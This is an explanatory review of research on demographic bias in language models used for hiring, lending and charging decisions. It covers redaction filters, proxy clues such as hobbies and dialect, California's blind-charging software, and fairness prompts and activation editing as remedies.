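Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, found large racial gaps in models' scores after redaction. They tested nine models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They used software to remove names, locations and other personal details, and instructed the models in capital letters not to judge candidates on protected attributes. For each model, they calculated how often each racial group scored at or above the median, then divided the lowest rate by the highest. The ratios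 ranged from 0.64 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1, and eight of the nine were below the four-fifths mark (0.8). The ratios for men and women were closer to parity, at 0.85 or higher.

With GPT-4o, 76.6 percent of Asian candidates passed, compared with 68.5 percent of White candidates, 65.9 percent of Black candidates and 59.3 percent of Native American and Alaska Native candidates. The groups may have differed in experience or in the jobs they applied for, so these figures don't show that the model discriminated. Comparing the lowest pass rate among seven groups with the highest also exaggerates the gap when some groups are small. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software and reports a ratio of 0.957 between those two rates for its own product. Still, employers can't count on redaction to produce equal pass rates.

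### Why do studies disagree about who benefits?

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names and favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models they tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Models that leaned towards Black names also tended to lean towards women. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when they tried to train out the old bias, replacing a bias against a group with one in its favour, and Gaebler and colleagues offer the same hypothesis. It is plausible, but neither team compared a model before and after that training.

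The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because the two teams disagree about GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minority applicants. They used a version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The tasks also differed greatly. Gaebler's team asked the model to rate a full application with interview transcripts, while Gao's team asked for a yes or no on a short profile.

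Outside hiring, several studies find that models treat Black people worse. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. In a mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, described in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. In *What's in a Name?* (Salinas de León, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates. Developers may have trained their models hardest on the most familiar test, the résumé with a Black name, but nobody seems to have shown this.

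Some of the disagreement comes from averaging. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A study that compared all Black applicants with all White ones could miss that. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) also found that Black men did especially badly, but they simulated systems that retrieve the résumés closest to a job description. Those systems don't write an answer, so training a chatbot to answer politely might not affect them.

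The format of the question could matter too. Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal and found no sign of it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. If the gaps in current models are usually that small, minor differences between experiments could easily change which group appears to benefit.

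For redaction, the direction matters less than the cause. Deleting a name removes whatever preference the model attached to it, for or against.

### Redacting prosecutors' files

Prosecutors in California already use automatic redaction routinely. A 2022 state law requires them to make their first decision on whether to charge someone from a report with no names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a redaction program they developed. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. A person still makes the decision, but the program has to identify which words to remove, just as a filter for model prompts does.

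The program extracts the narrative from a police report and has GPT-4.1 replace the sensitive details with placeholders, using the same label for a witness throughout. It then compares the output with the original and rejects any version that changes more than about a tenth of the characters beyond the expected redactions. That check would catch large alterations but would probably miss a single changed fact.

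Police reports are harder to redact than résumés. "Will" may be a person or a verb, and "black" may describe a suspect or a car. Walia and colleagues tested the redaction program bc2 on 1,067 reports and counted a report as a failure if the program missed even one item. Redaction reduced the share of reports containing something the law covers from 98.2 percent to 3.3 percent. The program also deletes locations, which the law doesn't require, and the failure rate was 6.7 percent when missed locations were counted.

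An earlier version failed on 30 percent of reports by that wider standard. Among other errors, it missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white female. The researchers found and fixed such errors using the same reports they used to measure the improvement, so the failure rate on new reports may be somewhat higher than 6.7 percent.

Other programs did much worse at finding names.

| Program | Reports with at least one name left |
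|---|---|
| bc2 | 2.1% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| bc1, the team's 2019 program, without local adjustments | 95.5% |

Privacy Filter found every name in the Japanese experiment, but each prompt there had one candidate's name in a labelled field. A police report can mention a dozen people over many pages, and one miss counts as a failure. The result for bc1, the Computational Policy Lab's 2019 program, also suggests that good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. The lab's *Blind charging*, on pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County, describes the algorithm as obscuring race "close to the theoretical limit". But without adjustment to each police department's reports, the program missed names almost everywhere.

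Walia and colleagues also tested whether the required deletions hide race. They had a model rate clues such as names, places and clothing in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the person arrested was White. The score below is the chance that, given one White and one non-White person from the same county, the predictions correctly identify which is which. Guessing would score 0.5.

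| Clues available | Score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.821 |
| Those left after the deletions the law requires | 0.702 |
| Those left after bc2 also deletes locations, hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only the county's population, the alleged offence and the report's structure | 0.529 |

The last row roughly represents what a prosecutor knows anyway. The law's deletions leave the score 0.173 above that row's, and the extra deletions close 0.075 of this gap, or about 43 percent. These figures assume perfect redaction, because the researchers removed whole categories of clues from the prediction and did not test the redacted text itself.

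None of this shows whether prosecutors make different decisions. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) studied an early deployment and found that charging rates barely changed. They had expected this because they had found little evidence that the office had been treating people differently by race. A larger randomised trial was planned for up to a dozen offices in three states, according to Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*. Walia and colleagues say the trial has finished but don't give its results.

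### When redaction works

Redaction works best when the information that reveals a person's group is in a few predictable places and the rest of the file is neutral. An online application form with a name field, a list of past jobs and no free text comes close to this, but a covering letter does not. The filter also has to be nearly perfect within each document, because a single "she" on the third page reveals the gender that the filter removed from the first.

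A company can test the filter before relying on it. For Maria Lopez's application, it would write a matching one from Mark Lopez, run both through the filter, and compare the outputs. If they are identical, the swapped words can't cause any difference between the scores. If one still contains "women's" and the other "men's", the filter has missed a sign of gender. The test takes little compute because it doesn't use the main model, but it finds only the signals that someone thought to vary.

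The main model must also accept the redacted version. Hoffstedde and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o suggests testing several placeholders and counting refusals, and Rozado's suggests using labels that don't imply a ranking. The deleted details must also be irrelevant to the decision, which is easier to guarantee for a teaching job than for medical advice.

Even if all of this goes well, redaction can only prevent the model from treating two applicants differently because of the deleted words. It doesn't guarantee equal pass rates, as the Texas applications and the Eightfold data show. The recruiter's remark that "women tend to leave this job" may also remain. Once every sign of Lopez's sex is gone from her application, the remark no longer clearly applies to her, but a model might reasonably infer that she is a woman because the recruiter brought it up.

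## What can a model still infer once the labels are gone?

Suppose a filter works perfectly on Maria Lopez's application, removing her name, her pronouns, the words "mother" and "women's", and the recruiter's remark. The application the model receives still mentions a fourteen-month career break, fluent Spanish, a few years of volunteering at a primary school and a reference describing her as supportive. None of these details states her sex or ethnicity, but most readers could make a decent guess at both.

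Redaction depends on fairness through unawareness, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines as making no explicit use of protected attributes. The system computes f(x), where x is everything it receives about a person except their group, a. The standard objection is that x often contains enough information to work out a. If some rule g(x) predicts the group accurately, a system that computes f(x, g(x)) can discriminate almost as effectively as one that receives the group directly. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason unawareness fails, and credits the point to several earlier papers, including one by Hardt and colleagues from 2016.

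Dwork and colleagues had already rejected the idea that removing group labels makes a system fair, as the title of their 2012 paper, *Fairness Through Awareness*, suggests. They proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, which requires an agreed measure of similarity for each task. Hardt and colleagues proposed that qualified people should have the same chance of a good outcome in every group, which requires group labels, at least to check the results. Redaction is appealing largely because it requires neither a similarity measure nor group labels.

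### How weak clues add up

Say that women are one and a half times as likely as men to mention volunteering with children. Anyone who starts from even odds and reads that detail should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, that the applicant is a woman. One such clue is nearly useless. But the odds from independent clues multiply, so ten of them give:

1.5¹⁰ = 57.7, and 57.7/(57.7 + 1) = 0.98

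That is about 98 percent certainty, without a single word that a filter would recognise as a group label.

Independence is a strong condition. It requires that, among women and among men separately, having one clue makes the others no more likely. A chess prize, a chess captaincy and a job coaching chess fail this condition, because all three mostly show that the applicant plays chess. The result also depends on the share of applicants who are women.

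| Ten clues, each worth 1.5 to 1 | Odds of a woman | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and all point to a woman | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |
| The same, but only one applicant in ten is a woman | 6.4 to 1 | 87% |
| Independent, but six point to a woman and four to a man | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| All ten repeat the same two facts | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| All ten repeat one fact | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The 98 percent figure is a little misleading, since ten clues rarely all point the same way. If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men have each trait, the average woman has six of the ten, and the four she lacks count as evidence that she is a man. Going with the majority of the clues, and tossing a coin for ties, would give the right answer about 73 percent of the time. With a hundred independent clues of the same strength, accuracy would rise to 98 percent. A résumé contains hundreds of words, but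 many of the clues in them overlap, so only an experiment can show how much a model can infer.

### Hobbies and languages

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how quickly such clues accumulate on anonymised résumés in Singapore. They collected 100 real job advertisements and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each. They then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and kept the rest of the résumé the same. The section had 40 versions, each suggesting one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes through details such as a kompang (drum) ensemble for Malay applicants, "building custom PCs" for men and "baking pastries" for women.

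The researchers asked a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity from different amounts of this section. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of each group that the model identifies correctly with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gender at random would give about 0.5.

| Clues on the résumé | F1 for gender |
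|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.980 |

Activities seem to matter most, but they also came before volunteering and hobbies in the sequence, so the three can't be ranked from the table. The ethnicity score rose from 0.130 without languages to about 0.97 with them, and the other details hardly changed it. Human volunteers who read the complete résumés did as well as the model, scoring 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

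Tan and colleagues chose the clues because they were stereotypical, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a model would score on ordinary résumés. Plenty of women build computers, and a model that relied on that clue would misidentify their gender.

The clues also affected decisions. Eighteen models compared each of these résumés with a version that had no such section. The win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the share of jobs in which a group got the top score varied by 6.3 points across groups. Chinese men ranked highest overall. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring.

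However, most of the models' sensitivity had little to do with the candidate's group. Adding the section typically moved the win rate about 10 points away from 50 percent, whatever the section contained. In the scoring test, every candidate for a job had the same qualifications and should have tied for first place, but the average group reached the top score in only about 30 percent of jobs. An employer might want to delete hobbies for this reason alone.

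### Dialect

Even after a filter deletes a line about hobbies, the grammar of a covering letter remains and can reveal the writer's dialect. In the best-known study of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistic method called the matched guise, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and rate the speakers. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, some of them matched for meaning, and had the models associate traits with the writers. The models linked African American English with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", and suggested less prestigious jobs. Larger models and training on human feedback did not fix the problem.

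Later tests confirm the basic finding in newer models. Törnberg had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about short texts written in both dialects. On average, the models judged the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. Every model showed this gap, and it was statistically significant for 14 of them. The gap for professional tone was 77 points, but that question comes close to asking about the dialect itself. Hireability is better evidence because the two versions of a text described the same person with the same experience.

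The same 19 models all rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors check most often but not the less visible one. The two experiments used different texts, so their figures can't simply be added together. But they suggest that redacting the name of a Black applicant who writes in African American English could remove a small advantage and leave a large penalty.

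In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. Each pair had an original in African American English and a standard English version written by a paid annotator. The models favoured standard English when they saw one tweet at a time, and more strongly when they saw both together. A tool that ranks applicants against each other may therefore penalise dialect more than one that scores them separately.

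Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, which contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' results. Deleting such a label would therefore help somewhat, but the remaining bias comes from the writing itself. In other versions of the Llama model, placing unlabelled tweets side by side did not always make the bias worse.

### Descriptive wording

People also tend to describe men and women in different words. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, each of the 2,484 résumés had twelve versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. One applicant was an "understanding" professional and "people manager" as a woman, and a "technical" professional and "technical lead" as a man. The men's salary advantage ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year, depending on the model and its instructions.

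To separate the effect of such wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers gave some candidates in their follow-up with 300 résumés a man's name and a woman's descriptions, or the reverse. They told the models to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior hiring expert. Here are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average salary estimate for the women's versions.

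| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Man's descriptive words | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (may be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For the ordinary recruiter, the name, title and pronouns accounted for 59 percent of the gap with DeepSeek, 36 percent with Llama and 32 percent with Mistral. For the senior expert, their effect was detectable only with Llama, where they accounted for 54 percent of the gap. The descriptive words had a detectable effect in all eight cases. A filter that deleted every name, title and pronoun would therefore leave a gap of 1 to 2.5 percent for the ordinary recruiter. With GPT-4o mini, it might not reduce the gap at all.

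These models are fairly old, and a language model generated most of the descriptive phrases, which the researchers did not check with human readers. The results also don't show how often real résumés differ in this way. If few women call themselves "understanding" on a résumé, this wording won't affect many of them.

### Questions with no clues at all

A model can also assign traits to the person asking a question, even when the question contains no evidence of them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this with 212 questions about subjects such as finance, travel and healthcare, from which they had removed anything that pointed to a group. One question was "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked 18 models to infer the writer's gender, race, income level and education, and whether the writer lived in a city.

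The right answer was always that the question doesn't reveal the writer's demographic traits. GPT-5 gave that answer almost every time. GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time, usually that the writer was a White, well-educated man from a city. In the cruise example, the model guessed a woman, on the assumption that women plan leisure travel in advance. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely guessed gender or race but guessed education for more than 95 percent of questions.

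The prompt told the models to make these guesses, so the results show how readily they speculate on request, not whether they normally speculate about someone who asks about cruises. The available answers probably affect the results too. When Keita and colleagues tested whether models could identify the race of their invented applicants, four models recognised White applicants as White in only 8 percent of cases, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

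When a model guesses by default that everyone is a White man, the query contains nothing for a filter to delete. Unlike a clue such as baking, this guess also doesn't distinguish one applicant from another.

### Guessing a group and acting on the guess

All this evidence mixes the claim that a model can work out someone's group from the remaining details with the claim that it treats the person differently as a result. A model might be able to identify every woman in a pile of résumés and still give them the same scores as men. It might also mark down a detail that is more common among women without linking it to sex, as an employer might mark down every career break.

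The salary experiment helps separate the effect of the words themselves from the effect of the gender they suggest. If words such as "technical lead" raised the salary estimate only by suggesting that the applicant was a man, they should have had little effect once the résumé began with "Mr." and "he/him". But they raised the estimate even with the name, title and pronouns held fixed, and the size of the effect depended on those details in only one of the eight cases. Most of the effect therefore probably came from the words themselves. Technical leads often do earn more than people managers, so it is not surprising that a model learned this association.

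The remedy depends on why a model rates women lower. If it penalises them because it has inferred that they are women, hiding the clues to their gender should help. If it rates "technical" above "understanding" regardless of gender, the employer has to decide whether that preference makes sense for the job. In legal terms, the first case resembles disparate treatment and the second disparate impact.

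The same doubt applies to the Singapore experiment. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club may suggest both that an applicant is male and that he has useful skills. They reply first that the groups ranked similarly in jobs dominated by men and jobs dominated by women. Second, when only the stated language varied, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, although none of the advertisements required a language. The second reply isn't decisive, because Mandarin could still be useful in a Singapore office. A better test would be to state every applicant's ethnicity and check whether the language still mattered.

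Panda and colleagues looked for signs that models act on their guesses about the person asking. They had three models answer each question normally, then again for a man and for a woman. The normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the sex the model had guessed. For questions where GPT-4.1 mini guessed a man, the normal answer's average distance was 0.93 from the version for a man and 0.96 from the version for a woman. The differences for the other two models were only 0.01 or 0.02.

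The researchers conclude that the guesses shape the answers, but the topic could explain the result without any hidden guess. A model that associates car repair with men might add beginner's advice when told that a woman is asking. That would make its answer less similar to the normal one, even if the normal one wasn't written for a man.

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence of what it detects. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three small open models, partly with sentences from real hospital notes. Some notes stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. The researchers looked for individual units in each model associated with race, then checked which words each unit made more likely.

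When notes openly stated that a patient was Black, the researchers found units associated with words such as "African" and "black". When notes only hinted at it, they found units associated with "Haiti" and "Caribbean". The models therefore had some internal response to race even when a note contained no explicit mention of it for a filter to remove. Reversing the effect of selected units changed some biased predictions, so those units did influence the output. But much of the bias remained, which suggests that many other parts of the network also contribute to it.

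Whether a proxy helps a model predict depends partly on what the model was trained to predict. Ceccon and colleagues trained simpler models on data they had deliberately distorted, and found that proxies combined with biased labels could be especially harmful. If a company trains a model to reproduce the decisions of managers who turned down qualified women, the model can use proxies to detect women and so predict those decisions more accurately. Detecting women would improve its accuracy much less if the past decisions had been fair.

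### Finding the features that reveal a group

Deleting the clues as well as the labels requires a way to decide what counts as a clue. Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining features at once. This gives a single measure of how much those features reveal about the attribute, but it doesn't identify which feature to remove.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for individual features in tabular data, meaning records with fixed columns such as income and occupation. The test is not for free text. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

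The test looks for any value, or range of values, that is unusually common in one group. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, half of them women, and that 20 list softball as a hobby, 19 of whom are women. Softball is a strong proxy for sex among the people who list it, because 95 percent of them are women. An average measure such as correlation would miss this. The correlation between softball and sex across all applicants is only 0.13, because 98 percent of them don't list softball.

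Sharma flags a feature if the group's share among people with some value reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence required, meaning how many times more common the value has to be inside the group than outside it. In the softball example, 19 of 500 women and 1 of 500 men list the sport, so the evidence is 19 to 1. With B set to 19 and π at 0.5, T is 0.95, and the test flags softball. (Twenty people are a small sample, so Sharma recommends calculating a margin of error as well.)

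The formula adjusts for the size of the group. If women were only 3 percent of applicants, a fixed threshold of 95 percent would require evidence of about 614 to 1, which almost nothing would reach. With B still at 19, the formula lowers the threshold to 37 percent. The company chooses B, which is convenient for a lender but leaves a regulator with little to enforce.

Sharma acknowledges that the test has a serious gap. It checks one feature at a time, so it would pass all ten weak clues described earlier. Each has a strength of only 1.5, but together they can identify a woman with 98 percent certainty. Lowering B to 1.5 would catch them, but it would also catch a large part of any normal résumé.

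### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a revealing feature also deletes any other information it contains. A long credit history is good evidence that someone repays loans, but it also reveals that the person isn't young. Sharma suggests capping the length. If every history longer than ten years counted as ten, the lender could still identify newcomers to credit but couldn't distinguish a borrower of 45 from one of 75.

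Sharma's general method learns such a change automatically. A second model calculates a correction for each person from the features that passed the test and adds it to the feature that failed. This model is trained to lower the largest share that any group has in any range of the corrected feature, with an adjustable penalty for large corrections. It requires data on people's groups only during training.

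One experiment used California census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Education failed a version of the test with B set to 3 because people who had not finished high school were disproportionately likely to belong to the census category "some other race". The table shows the results of several treatments. Accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. It was 0.887 when education was deleted.

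| Treatment of education | Group's largest share in any range | Gain in accuracy over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Heavy adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The medium adjustment removed most of the group signal and kept 77 percent of the accuracy gained from knowing someone's education. Adding random noise did much worse because it also obscured the useful information. But the full gain was about one percentage point, so in this case a lender could have deleted education and lost very little accuracy.

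The main results don't establish whether the predictions became more equal between groups. The other features together could still reveal race, and the adjusted version of education is calculated partly from those features. Using group data in training may also cause legal problems, which Sharma does not claim to have resolved.

The method can't be applied directly to Lopez's covering letter, because text like this has no column for clues to the writer's sex. Sharma outlines a version for language models, in which a classifier would estimate how strongly a text reveals the writer's group, and a second program would rewrite the texts that reveal too much. The paper reports no test of this version.

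### Rewriting into standard dialect

One of Sharma's suggestions for that second program is to translate a query into standard English before the main model receives it. This should help with dialect bias. In the experiments by Törnberg and by Kondapally and colleagues, the standard version of each text received the better ratings, so a perfect translation would remove the penalty.

A perfect translation is hard to guarantee because dialects have their own grammar. In African American English, "she be working late" means she often works late. A careless rewriter might produce "she is working late", which is about tonight. In a job reference, that would turn evidence that she works hard into a trivial remark. Sharma notes that researchers have not extensively tested whether translations into standard American English preserve meaning. The rewriters tested on news articles also sometimes invented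 content.

Even an accurate translation loses information. If a job involves formal writing, the employer has a legitimate interest in how applicants write, and a covering letter translated into flawless standard English would mislead the employer about those who don't write that way. If the job involves talking to customers who use the dialect, the translation hides a relevant skill. It is also somewhat insulting to make fair treatment depend on correcting people's language, though an applicant who gets an interview as a result may not mind.

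### Erasing the group inside the model

A different approach leaves the text unchanged and removes information about the group from the model's internal representation of the text. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. If sex tends to shift these vectors in a consistent direction, a researcher can estimate that direction from many examples and remove it from each vector.

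Here is an invented case with only two numbers. Suppose that Lopez's application has the vector (5, 10) and that the direction associated with sex is (0.8, 0.6). The amount of her vector that lies along that direction is:

5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = 10

Subtracting 10 × (0.8, 0.6), or (8, 6), leaves (−3, 4). The dot product of this new vector with (0.8, 0.6) is −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0, so it has no component along that direction. The rest of the model then uses (−3, 4).

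This usually requires examples labelled by group, which a company may not be allowed to collect. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with models that predicted whether other users would find an answer on the website Stack Exchange helpful. In place of labels for gender or country, they tried using the short biographies that writers had posted on their profiles. They turned both the answers and the biographies into vectors, found the directions in which the two varied together most strongly, and erased those directions from the answer vectors.

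In some cases the biographies reduced differences between groups more than explicit labels did, possibly because a biography contains many hints about a person, while a label records only one attribute. But using biographies sometimes made predictions of which answers were helpful less accurate. That makes sense, because a biography also reveals what someone knows. If professional programmers write better answers about programming, removing everything that sounds like a programmer also removes some of what made the answers good.

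The same would happen with Lopez. If childcare experience and being a woman shift the vector in nearly the same direction, erasing gender also erases much of the experience, and an applicant for a nursery job would lose credit for it. The method removes only straight-line relationships between the vector and the group, so a more complicated pattern could survive, and a later part of the model might still use it.

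The experiment by Hu and colleagues points to a similar difficulty, since much of the bias remained after they reversed the units most clearly linked to race. But they altered only a small number of units in the last few layers, so a broader method might remove more of it.

Kondapally and colleagues instead retrained a model to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard English version. This reduced bias on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared two tweets side by side. An employer would have to test the retrained model in the same format that its recruiters use.

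Erasure and retraining both require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no such access and can change only the text it sends.

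## Does telling the model to be fair reduce discrimination?

A company that can't edit a model can still add an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. This takes very little effort and can't damage an application the way a careless rewriter can. In principle, it also covers clues that a filter would miss, such as Maria Lopez's career break. But the clues stay in the prompt, so the instruction works only if the model can disregard them when told to, and in 2023 it seemed that a model could.

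### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model suggest decisions that someone might automate and write a paragraph about each. They discarded the unsuitable ones and kept 70, including decisions about parole, mortgages, organ transplants, judging a figure skating competition and going on a date. In every case, a yes was the favorable outcome for the person described.

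Each of the 70 paragraphs had blanks for age, gender and race. Filling them with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 questions. In a second version, a name signalled race and gender, and only age was stated explicitly.

The researchers recorded the probability p that Claude would answer "yes" rather than "no", and converted it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old white man. Zero means no difference, and a positive score means that Claude favoured the group. If the white man has a 50 percent chance of a yes, a score of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent. The researchers used log odds because a plain difference in percentages can make a real preference look small when a yes is already likely. If the white man has a 95 percent chance, for example, another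 group's chance can be at most 5 percentage points higher.

With no instruction to be fair, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and the non-white groups, and was less likely to say yes to people over 60. The racial preferences were stronger when the question stated a person's race than when a name hinted at it. Emotional phrasing made the preferences larger, and a dry bulleted list made them smaller. In one variation, the researchers added coded language such as "clean-cut, all-American type" to suggest that the user wanted a white man, but the direction of Claude's preferences stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring about slanted prompts, though a recruiter's remark that women tend to leave would be more explicit than the language tested.

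Tamkin and colleagues then added sentences to the end of the questions. In the simplest version, they wrote that it was "really important" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, and in stronger versions they repeated "really" two or four times. Another version disavowed affirmative action. In a longer one, they ruled out discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal trouble. They also tried telling Claude that it was seeing the full profile because of a technical quirk, and that it should imagine the same profile without any protected characteristics and decide accordingly, in effect leaving the redaction to the model.

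The legal warning and the imagined redaction struck the best balance, each with an average score of about 0.15 across seven traits. A score of 0.15 raises a 50 percent chance of a yes to 54 percent, or a 90 percent chance to 91 percent.

A model could also reach a discrimination score of zero by giving everyone the same answer, so the researchers checked how much the instructions had changed the decisions. Claude's answers before and after adding the instructions had a correlation of about 0.92, so it still mostly favoured the same cases. But correlation ignores a shift that affects everyone equally. If the legal warning had cut every person's chance by 20 points, the correlation would have been a perfect 1. The questions also had no right answers, so nobody could say whether the altered decisions were better.

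The discrimination score varied about as much between writing styles as it did between instructions. If a bulleted list can change the score as much as a warning about the law, a longer and messier prompt might undo the benefit of the instructions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly tested paragraph-long descriptions, and they did not endorse using models for high-stakes decisions like these.

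### Adding a careers page

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with tests like these and got the same good result. Then they made the prompts more like an employer's. They gave 111 real IT résumés names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a short reminder of the law, and another nearly copied the legal warning that had worked on Claude 2. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The fourth and longest was a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring.

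With a bare prompt, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points, and gaps for single combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller.

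The gap in the Meta prompt disappeared when the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 percent.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that prompting is an unreliable remedy. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that the instructions had no effect. Every prompt in their main results included one, so the gaps might have been larger without it.

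Lower acceptance rates may also explain part of the increase. With the bare prompt, the open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, which left little room for a preference to show. With the realistic prompts they accepted 40 to 83 percent, and Mistral's rate fell from 87 to 40 percent. A gap of 2 points around 87 percent is about 0.18 in log-odds, which is equivalent to a gap of 4 points around 40 percent. The lower acceptance rate alone could therefore have doubled Mistral's gap, but it can't explain a rise to 11 points.

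### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative is to edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method, affine concept editing, is a relative of the erasure method that removes a direction associated with sex from an application's vector. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group at every layer, or stage of processing.
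2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differ. Adjust it for how much each number normally varies, and scale it to a length of 1. Call the result u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model processes a real application, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, which moves it to the midpoint along u and leaves everything else alone.

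Suppose again that Maria Lopez's application has the vector (5, 10) and that u is (0.8, 0.6), which puts her at 10 along u. Mark Lopez's application has the vector (1, 7), which puts him at 5. If the average woman is at 8 and the average man at 4, the midpoint is 6.

- Maria: (5, 10) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 7.6)
- Mark: (1, 7) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 7.6)

The two applications are now identical, because they differed only along u. Plain erasure would also have made them identical, but at (−3, 4), which is much further from the numbers the model normally handles. In early trials, erasure left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

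The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked on résumés with no names, where a name filter would have had nothing to remove. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to these résumés, the models preferred candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of that preference too, even though the researchers had calculated its direction from unrelated texts.

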